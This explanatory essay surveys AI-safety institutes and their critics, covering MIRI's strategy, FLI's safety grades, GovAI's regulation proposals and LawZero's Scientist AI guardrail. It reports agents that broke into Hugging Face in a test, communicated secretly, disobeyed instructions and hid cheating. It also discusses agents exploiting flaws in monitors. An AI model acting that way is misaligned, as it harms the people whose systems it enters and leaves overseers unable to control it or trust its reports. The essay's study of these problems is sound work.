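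An independent institute can also drop a subject without a faculty's approval. MIRI has changed its main strategy about five times since 2000. Such institutes can act quickly too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a call to pause AI training eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Because their promotion doesn't depend on publishing in prestigious journals, researchers at these institutes can spend years on a question that no journal covers.

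The same freedom removes some useful checks. Universities appoint people through panels and journals send papers to referees, but an independent institute has to find its own critics or do without them. It also needs donors, who bring their own pressures. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit, but it now takes money from two governments.

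### MIRI: from hastening superintelligence to trying to stop it

MIRI's founders at first wanted to hasten smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. If so, safety would need no special work, and with every year of delay people would die whom a wise machine could have saved. When Yudkowsky began to study how to make such a machine friendly, he decided that the assumption was completely wrong. MIRI dates its turn to the alignment problem to about 2003. Bostrom later defended much the same conclusion, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If greater intelligence doesn't bring better morals, speed is dangerous, because a powerful machine may arrive before anyone knows how to give it good goals.

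From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and clear reasoning. In 2013 it turned to a theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. Its researchers thought nobody could yet describe how a reliable advanced agent would reason, even in principle and with unlimited computing power. They looked for places where the existing theory failed.

One such place concerns a machine that designs its own successor. Suppose that a machine acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action is safe. It is now considering whether to build a more intelligent machine that will follow the same rule with the same axioms. It can't predict what the cleverer machine will do, so it has to reason in general terms: the successor will act only when *T* proves an action safe, and so all its actions will be safe. To complete this argument, the first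 machine must prove within *T* that, for every action *a*,

if *T* proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe.

A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 prevents a useful machine from proving the line above, however obvious it looks. Löb showed that for any axioms *T* strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" for some statement *P*, then *T* also proves *P*. A machine that could prove the line above for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including releasing a deadly virus, which would make its proofs worthless. So a machine with sound axioms can't approve its successor in this way.

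The successor could use weaker axioms, which the first machine can prove trustworthy, but each later successor would need weaker axioms still. A machine that starts with ten such levels has none left after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013. MIRI's researchers later made some progress by replacing proof with probability, since a machine can assign a very high probability to its future conclusions being right without being able to prove that they are.

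Today's AI systems don't choose their actions by proving theorems, so solving this problem would not directly make them safer. The best defence of the work is that if nobody can explain how an idealised machine could trust a changed version of itself, there is little reason to expect real machines to keep their goals through many rounds of redesign. AI companies now want their systems to help design the next ones, so the question is less remote than it was in 2013.

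In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved more engineering. From 2018 it kept most of its results private by default, because it feared they might help people build dangerous AI sooner. The policy made sense if the danger was real, but it prevented outsiders from judging the work. In December 2020 Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

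After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy and public argument its priorities in 2023. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained in January 2024 that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful that governments might act. GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on how long it would take for AI to reach general human-level ability. The median estimate was nine years, and the mean was 14.6, largely because one person said 52.

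The public took the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide shutdown was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

MIRI wants an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the aim as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. If governments won't go that far, MIRI would like them to build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to halt a dangerous project later. Bourgon thought even this was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan he knew of. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level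 catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research together.

MIRI doesn't oppose superintelligence as such, and its leaders think it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built it. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should not attempt alignment with current human intelligence. They would first enhance human intelligence, then leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted.

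Some of MIRI's staff and readers disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, argued in a note to the announcement that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning, and that officials needed technical arguments for safety standards more than the public needed philosophical ones. A reader replied that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader pointed out that nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for a nonexistent ether before Einstein reframed the problem.

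This is a fair objection to the claim that alignment is hopeless. It is a weaker objection to MIRI's policy, because a field that depends on an unpredictable breakthrough has good reason to want more time. MIRI's critics and its leaders could both be right if alignment can be solved but takes thirty years, while the companies need only ten to build superintelligence.

### The Future of Life Institute: from meetings to campaigns

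The founders of the Future of Life Institute set out in 2014 to bring people together, fund research and influence public debate. In January 2015 they held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from universities and companies, along with specialists in law, economics and ethics. Many AI researchers still considered talk of AI risk embarrassing, and the organisers wanted to show them that respected colleagues took the risk seriously.

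After the meeting, the institute published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Anyone who builds machines could support that goal, whatever they thought of superintelligence, and thousands of people signed. An attached list of research questions covered near-term problems, such as who is liable when a driverless car crashes, as well as the control of much more capable systems. A donation from Elon Musk funded a grant competition the same year, so newly interested researchers could apply for money at once.

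The second large meeting took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering, and the organisers hoped to repeat their success. Participants discussed a long list of draft principles and kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of them supported. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Another is that people should not assume any upper limit on what AI will be able to do.

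A 90 per cent threshold makes it hard to dismiss the principles as one faction's opinion, but it also favours wording vague enough for almost everyone to accept. Developers could sign without changing their plans, and the principles included no means of enforcement. They described the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled in 2013 in terms that companies could endorse, but did not change the incentives that caused it.

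In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not agree. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. Yudkowsky refused, saying that the letter asked for too little.

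No large developer announced a pause. Six months would have been too short to solve alignment, so the proposal depended on companies using the time to write rules they would keep afterwards. But the letter gave journalists and politicians a simple question to ask, and MIRI cites the public statements Bengio and others made that year as one reason for hoping governments might act.

The Future of Life Institute has since tried to hold individual AI companies accountable for their conduct. It first published an index of their safety practices in 2024. In the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Institute staff collected published documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June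 2026, and sent the companies a questionnaire.

The reviewers then graded each company in each area from A+ to F, explained their grades briefly and suggested improvements. They used absolute standards, so every company could have done well or badly. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Score in 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety in 2026 |
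|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Companies did worst in existential safety. The Future of Life Institute writes in its summary that none scored above C-, but no grade in its table is higher than D+. Reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate" and doubted that reading a model's internal workings or its written reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities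 grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

Small changes in the letter grades may mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 below the boundary for C+, and xAI would have avoided an F with another 0.05 points. Large gaps, such as the one between Anthropic and Mistral, are better evidence of real differences between companies. Even these partly reflect how much a company publishes, since reviewers can't give credit for precautions they don't know about. The institute wants to reward openness, but a secretive company could be safer than its grade suggests.

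The panel is independent of the companies but less independent of the institutes. It includes Russell, who directs CHAI; Robert Trager, who leads GovAI's work on international governance; and two professors affiliated with Mila, which Bengio founded. Their expertise qualifies them to judge, but a reader who rejects the institutes' view of existential risk has little reason to accept the panel's grades on it.

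The Future of Life Institute now campaigns for new laws. Its press release *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* appears alongside announcements of a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, launched in February 2026, and a declaration of principles by conservative, progressive and civil society groups in March. Also in March, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute to protect families from dangerous AI companion apps, an issue that has little to do with extinction.

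### GovAI: advice on how to regulate

GovAI has been independent of Oxford since 2021, and its researchers write mainly for officials, companies and other specialists. Its early work followed Dafoe's 2018 agenda, which divides AI governance into three areas: the technical landscape (what AI could do, how soon and with what dangers), politics (how companies, governments and citizens would compete or cooperate over AI), and ideal governance (which institutions people would choose if they could agree).

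The areas depend on one another. A treaty to limit the training of powerful AI, for example, will fail if inspectors can't detect the training, which is a technical problem, or if a country expects to gain more by cheating, which is a political one. Dafoe wanted specialists in each area to work on such problems together.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues at universities, think tanks and AI companies, is a good example of the institute's work. It concerns "frontier" models, by which Anderljung and his colleagues mean highly capable, general-purpose AI models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A model that helped an amateur to design a biological weapon would be one. Such models are hard to regulate for three reasons:

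- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, and users may find further abilities later.
- Nobody can reliably prevent misuse of a model after its release, because users keep finding ways round its safeguards.
- Models spread. Once a developer publishes a model, or a thief steals it, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it.

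Ordinary product law, which mostly deals with harm after it happens, would therefore act too late. A regulator has to examine a model before its release, and in some cases before training. Anderljung and his colleagues proposed that governments begin by setting up a process for writing safety standards and updating them as knowledge improves. Developers of frontier models should register and report on their work, so that regulators know what is being developed. The standards must also be enforceable, either through an agency that can punish violations or through licensing.

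The first standards would require a developer to assess a model's dangers before release, let outside experts test it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. If tests showed that a model was good at finding software flaws, the developer might give it first to the companies whose software is at risk, delay the general release, and watch how people use it. If someone then found a way to make the model much more dangerous, the developer would have to restrict or withdraw it.

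Licensing would give regulators the most power, because a developer without a licence could not legally release, or perhaps even train, a frontier model. It would also be the easiest measure to abuse. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance departments more easily than small ones, and might help write rules that keep competitors out. Anderljung and his colleagues discuss this danger, but several of them worked at companies that would have applied for the first licences. Limiting the rules to the few most capable models reduces the burden on small firms, but could miss a cheaper model that turns out to be dangerous.

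Unlike MIRI, GovAI's researchers assumed in this work that companies would keep building more capable systems and that good rules could make this acceptably safe. Their proposals are much easier for a government to adopt than a worldwide halt. But the proposals would be inadequate if MIRI is right that no available test can show a superintelligent system to be safe, because a regulator would then have no sound basis for granting a licence.

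### LawZero: an AI that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to build a different kind of AI. Booth (2025) reported the launch on 3 June in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in developing modern neural networks. He had known the arguments about loss of control for over a decade, but thought the danger was far in the future. He told Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that ChatGPT changed his mind and that concern for his children made him act.

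Bengio attributes the danger to the way companies train AI. They first train a model to imitate human writing, from which it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that people like, or for completing tasks, which encourages it to influence people and events. The result may be a system with goals that nobody chose. FHI's researchers looked for ways to confine such a system, and Russell wants a machine to remain unsure of what people want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without having goals in it.

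Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the theory further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which describes the system's central part, the Predictor. Given a statement in ordinary language and some context, the Predictor returns the probability that the statement is true.

To train the Predictor, engineers would use much the same text as for other models but label it differently. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this person wrote, on this date, that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the Earth is round. Engineers would label only measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs as facts. The Predictor has to explain why people wrote what they did, and the possible explanations must always include that the claim is true. It therefore has to assign a probability to the claim itself, even on topics where its training data contain only opinions.

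To illustrate such reasoning, suppose a company says that its new drug is effective. Half of such drugs work, and the company would praise a good drug 95 per cent of the time and a useless one 90 per cent of the time. Its statement therefore raises the probability that the drug works only from 50 to 51 per cent. If an independent trial then has a positive result, which happens with 80 per cent of good drugs and 5 per cent of useless ones, the probability rises to 94 per cent. A model that only imitated what companies write would have praised the drug from the start.

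The Predictor would learn only from how well it explains a fixed set of past data, not from what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence invariance". An AI rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions might try to make the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by killing everyone. The Predictor would have no such reward, so it could forecast that its own answer will cause a panic without having any incentive to cause or prevent one.

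### How Scientist AI could check other systems

LawZero would first use the Predictor as a guardrail on AI agents built by other companies. When an agent proposes an action, such as running a program on a bank's computers, the Predictor would estimate how likely the action is to cause a particular kind of harm, and the guardrail would block it if the risk is above a limit. Companies already use AI systems to monitor their agents, but the monitor is often another agent trained in the same way. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this was like relying on a prison guard who can be corrupted.

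The Predictor's own answers would go through the same check. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives the answer with the odds if it says nothing. Suppose the probability of harm is 5 per cent with the answer and 1 per cent without it. The odds rise from 1:99 to 1:19, or about fivefold, so a guardrail that allows no more than a doubling would withhold the answer. The mathematics can't determine the right limit, which Bengio regards as a choice for society that should depend on the kind of harm.

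The guardrail works only if the Predictor is honest, and training might produce a dishonest one by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the chance of this. They group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the data. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply that share. At every stage of training, then,

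probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If the share of dangerous Predictors, *R*, is one in a billion and training multiplies it by a factor, *C*, of at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious plot would require many false answers that fit together, such as calling each step of an attack harmless. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

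The inequality is easy to accept, so the argument depends on those two expectations. Nobody has measured either one in a large neural network, and Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that both are small. They also do not provide a finished method for labelling the data. Their result does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people, and the Predictor could still have hidden beliefs that it can't put into words. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

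Critics also object that a safe predictor is easy to turn into a dangerous agent. A company could list a thousand possible actions, ask the Predictor which is most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out and repeat. The Predictor would have no goals of its own, but the whole system would behave much like the agents Bengio fears. As with Drexler's services, demand for agents would give somebody a reason to try this. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a blog post, similarly predicts that Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents.

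Bengio replies that he intends to build such an agent himself, but with the guardrail inside it. If a guardrail is added to somebody else's agent, the agent may learn where the guardrail makes mistakes and exploit them. If LawZero trains one network both to choose actions and to judge their risks, it can stop the agent from relying on actions whose risks the network can't judge well. The Predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the system would reject an action when the estimated reliability was low.

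This plan is a good answer to the objection that LawZero ignores what customers want. But its safety has not yet been established, because Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their 2026 result does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor. The plan also would not stop a developer from deliberately removing the guardrail. Bengio accepts this, and wants a treaty in which countries agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

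### LawZero in late 2026

LawZero has not yet shown a working Scientist AI. Bengio plans to train small models from scratch and retrain existing large ones, hoping to show that they become more honest without losing ability. Retraining is much cheaper, but the mathematical argument applies only to a model trained by the new method from the start. LawZero cannot afford to build a full-sized version, so Bengio needs results that would persuade a company or a government to build one. BetaKit reports that LawZero is arranging its own computing capacity in Canada with new money from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives 2027 as the target for LawZero's first working products.

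That may be too late, as some critics argue, because frontier systems improve so quickly. In response, Bengio plans to produce something useful at each stage, beginning with a rough guardrail that might not meet all the theory's conditions but could still catch some dangerous actions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Bengio says in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that he now expects serious trouble sooner and that LawZero has changed its programme to aim for earlier results. LawZero first aims to show that a different way of training can produce AI that does not cheat at its tasks and conceal the cheating.

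In the same interview, Bengio called for a halt to developing ever more capable systems until people know how to control them. He and MIRI therefore now want much the same thing from governments, although MIRI's leaders doubt that anyone alive can solve alignment and Bengio thinks he has found a way.

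## Critics who say the institutes study the wrong thing or in the wrong way

By late 2026 Bengio, MIRI and several people inside the AI companies were warning that AI could end human life. Some critics think such warnings distract from the harm AI already does. Others object to the moral outlook behind the institutes' research, and one of the most detailed criticisms came from two researchers who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes.

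### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument starts from the premise that public attention is limited. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and if it devotes them to a machine that doesn't exist yet, it has less time for people who have lost a job or a loan because of software already in use. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", cited in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Three years later Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made much the same complaint, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

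Some critics add that the distraction suits the AI companies. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the extinction story is "imposed by the AI industry itself". A company that talks about a future machine does not have to answer for the product it sells now. When it warns that its software might overpower humanity, it is also telling investors how capable the software is. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *AI's existential crisis* that because the public funds and fuels AI, people should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn their own technology threatens human existence.

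The best evidence against the distraction argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers measured how different portrayals of AI's risks, some of them apocalyptic, affected participants' views. Concern about current problems remained high even after dramatic warnings, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants consistently gave more weight to bias, misinformation and job losses than to extinction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of "alertness to present problems".

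Hoes had no obvious wish to help the institutes, and called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains about that phrase but welcomes her finding. It advises readers to presume that claims of distraction are false unless someone shows otherwise.

The experiments measured what people think, and people can worry about two things at once, but money spent on one problem can't also be spent on the other. Suppose warnings of extinction persuade a research council to move £3 million of its £10 million AI budget to alignment. Researchers who study bias lose that money even if every member of the council is as worried about bias as before. But the warnings might instead persuade the government to double the council's budget, and then both groups could gain. A survey of attitudes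 can't show which of these happens. Legislators who care about both problems may likewise have time to pass only one bill.

To find out, somebody would have to compare grants, hearings and laws before and after the warnings became prominent. The comparison would be hard to interpret because ChatGPT increased interest in every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

The warnings also may not attract much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, talk of extinction is unlikely to be distracting the public, but critics are right that campaigners would do better to talk about issues that affect people's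 daily lives.

### Whom the warnings serve

Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story is hard to square with the order of events. Bostrom wrote about badly programmed superintelligence in 2002, and MIRI had turned to the alignment problem by about 2003, years before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies took the idea from the institutes and people around them, then brought it to a far larger audience.

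Some people who warn that AI could kill everyone are plainly sincere. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes him as writing "This is not a marketing stunt". Coxon said executives choose mild words for the press and admit their fear in private. Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

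Sincerity does not fully answer the critics, however, because a sincere belief can also be profitable. In TheWrap's *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, Coxon says that people at Anthropic keep building a technology they fear because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. On this reasoning, fear of AI is a reason to build it. TechCentral.ie points out that companies asking governments to take more responsibility often want a huge expansion of data centres at public expense and foster the impression that AI is inevitable.

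Whether a warning serves the companies depends largely on what the speaker asks for. A developer that warns of extinction and then lobbies for light regulation may gain prestige without giving anything up. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would end the frontier developers' main work. The kind of licensing GovAI's researchers considered falls in between, because it could help large companies as well as restrict them. The charge is therefore much stronger against some of the companies than against the institutes.

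People who distrust AI companies can also use the warnings against them. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, but finds the risk of catastrophe clear enough to ask why "ruthless private companies" have such power over the future. TheWrap says raising the threat is laudable and complains that the companies still face too little oversight.

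### Gebru and Torres on the field's ancestry

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the trouble goes back further than the companies. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their 2024 paper by asking how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, became a dominant goal of the field. The name in the title stands for seven related movements:

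- Transhumanism: using technology to improve human beings and their abilities.
- Extropianism: an especially optimistic form of transhumanism.
- Singularitarianism: the expectation that machines will soon set off an intelligence explosion.
- Cosmism: the hope that intelligent life will spread through space and transform it.
- Rationalism: here, an online community interested in clear reasoning, which grew up largely around Yudkowsky's writing.
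- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism.

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, whose members wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among people who want to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while developers use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can develop safety protocols for such systems.

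Part of this criticism is historical, and much of that history is accurate. The word "transhumanism" dates from 1957, and the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised it, was also a prominent eugenicist. MIRI's founders set out to create a superintelligent machine, and FHI spent its first years on human enhancement. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves and describe the earliest as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Critics can also point to a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996.

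The rest is inference. Showing that eugenicist attitudes survive in AI laboratories would require evidence about the people who work there now, such as what they believe and how it affects their designs. Face recognition software may fail on dark skin because its training photographs mostly show light skin, whatever its designers think about the far future. The claim that people talk about safety to avoid responsibility is about motives, and tracing where their ideas came from cannot establish it. An idea's origin also doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical measure of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination.

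Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the paper, adds that not everyone associated with these movements holds all of these views, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection to them. The criticism applies to the ideas behind the race to build AGI and doesn't establish what any particular researcher believes. The paper's practical conclusion is also closer to the positions of some institutes than its tone suggests. Drexler, at FHI, likewise preferred systems for particular tasks, and MIRI wants nobody to build a superintelligent machine for now.

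### Fearing extinction without longtermism

People can reject longtermism and still worry about extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2021) severely criticise longtermism in *Democratising Risk*, but they find a strong case that people with different theories of value should want to prevent extinction. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of possible people would never be born.

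The expected number of lives saved by reducing existential risk is the number of people at stake multiplied by the reduction in risk, so longtermism, which counts future people, makes it much larger. About 8 billion people are alive today. Cremer and Kemp quote a low estimate by Jason Matheny that 10¹⁶ people, or 10 million billion, could live in the future even if humanity never leaves the Earth.

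| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Counting only people alive today | Counting 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |

A longtermist who accepts these figures should prefer the tiny reduction in the bottom row to saving 99 million living people for certain. Few others would agree, and this kind of reasoning alarms critics. But the top row does not depend on an unusual moral view. Anyone who thinks AI adds even one percentage point to the chance of extinction has as much reason to act as if facing a disaster expected to kill 80 million people. At Hubinger's 10 per cent, the expected death toll would be 800 million.

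The disagreement then is about whether the risk is really that large, and some critics reject such percentages altogether. Two long-standing sceptics of environmental predictions of doom wrote *p(Doom) Is Stupid* in Breakthrough Journal. They want researchers to trace the steps by which a catastrophe could happen and to question the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. They see little evidence that the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted of their own volition. But they note that those agents communicated secretly, disobeyed instructions and covered up cheating, and that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage. They expect the remedies to be less sweeping than campaigners think.

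This is good advice about method, but it gives officials no way to compare AI with other dangers. Someone dividing a budget between pandemics and AI has to judge how likely each disaster is, even if they never write down a percentage.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism from inside

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER when they posted "Democratising Risk" in December 2021. They call the study of global catastrophe vital, but argue that it has been dominated by one school of thought, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". They trace this approach to Bostrom's early papers and describe it as a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that a world is better the more total well-being it contains, so that adding happy people improves it. Strong longtermism is the view that in some decisions people ought to choose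 whatever is best for the very long run.

These views affect the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's 2013 definition included any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition would class a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction by nuclear war. Most people would probably find that classification absurd.

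Toby Ord's later definition refers only to the destruction of "humanity's long-term potential". He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect on what its potential is. But researchers have to know what they are protecting before they can say what threatens it. The definition also leaves open how much potential has to be lost and how likely the loss has to be, so two careful researchers could examine the same danger and disagree about whether it qualifies.

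Almost everyone would regard extinction or permanent subjection to machines as a disaster, so a defender can reply that such borderline cases hardly matter for AI. But the definition still affects policy. MIRI's leaders want a halt that eventually ends, because they still hope for superintelligence one day. Someone who sees no loss in a future without superintelligence could support a permanent ban.

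Cremer and Kemp also consider the field unrepresentative. Most of its centres are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. Much of its money comes from a few technology billionaires, some of whom also have advisory posts. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men.

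Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that none of this shows the field's conclusions are false. Specialists in every field are unrepresentative, and factual questions such as the laws of physics shouldn't be decided by vote. But they argue that research on existential risk also involves choices about which futures are worth having and which dangers are worth accepting, and that philosophers have no special right to make those choices for everyone else. They also give a practical reason for including a wider range of people, citing a mathematical model in which Lu Hong and Scott Page showed that a varied group can solve problems better than a more uniform group of individually better problem-solvers. The model gives some reason to recruit more widely, but it does not show how large the benefit would be in research on extinction.

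### Could the research make matters worse?

Cremer and Kemp worry most that fear of extinction could be used to excuse almost anything. Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended. Nuclear weapons gave the American president sole authority to order an attack that could kill many millions, and helped to justify secrecy that weakened democratic control.

Cremer and Kemp see a warning sign in Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which is about how to protect a civilisation if almost anyone could build a weapon of mass destruction. One possibility it describes is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that every citizen would wear so that officials could watch for dangerous behaviour. Bostrom's defenders can say he was exploring a hypothetical case, but Cremer and Kemp answer that he published the paper in a policy journal, with a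 box headed "Policy Implications", and promoted it to a wide audience.

For AI, the danger Cremer and Kemp warn of depends on what governments would have to monitor. To limit the largest training runs, they would have to watch chips and data centres, which is much less intrusive than watching every citizen. If cheaper computers could eventually train dangerous models, governments would have to monitor many more people, and the warning would fully apply.

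They also asked why researchers who feared AI so much usually recommended work on aligned AI instead of a delay or a ban, when the same field was readier to stop dangerous experiments in biology. They suspected that many researchers either believed technological progress could not be stopped or wanted the future that AI promised. As a counterexample to the first belief, they cited weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned its hostile use and seems to have discouraged further research. Part of this criticism is now out of date, because the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023 and MIRI has since made a halt its main demand.

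### What Cremer and Kemp proposed, and who adopted it

Cremer and Kemp recommend dividing the subject into four inquiries:

- Extinction ethics: whether, and why, human extinction would be bad.
- Existential ethics: which kinds of future society would be better or worse.
- Catastrophic risk: what could cause a global disaster, and how likely it is.
- Extinction risk: what could cause human extinction, including disasters that begin on a smaller scale.

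People who disagree about the ideal future could then still work together on the causes of extinction. Journalists might also stop confusing extinction with existential catastrophe, as they did when they reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance that everyone dies. The disadvantage is that a permanent loss of control to machines that leave people alive would not count as extinction. Researchers would have to explain separately why it was bad, although few people would need persuading.

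Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, and to borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, which examine how vulnerable people are as well as the hazards they face. Their most important proposal is to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and to put the field's policy recommendations before assemblies of ordinary citizens. They cite citizens' assemblies on climate change, which recommended far-reaching measures after their members had studied the subject.

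One objection is that an assembly might care too little about future people, who have the most to lose from extinction but cannot attend. Cremer and Kemp reply that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate a risk of mass death if they know they could be among the dead. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a weak public response to extinction messages, which gives some reason for doubt, but people who hear evidence for several weekends may respond differently from people who read an advertisement.

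No institute seems to have adopted all of Cremer and Kemp's proposals. CSER comes closest in practice, since it defines existential risk more narrowly and studies many dangers together, but it worked in a similar way before the paper, so the paper didn't cause this. FHI could hardly have hired a wider range of people, because the university had already frozen its hiring. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute now appeal to voters and legislators, but they decide what to recommend before they seek public support.

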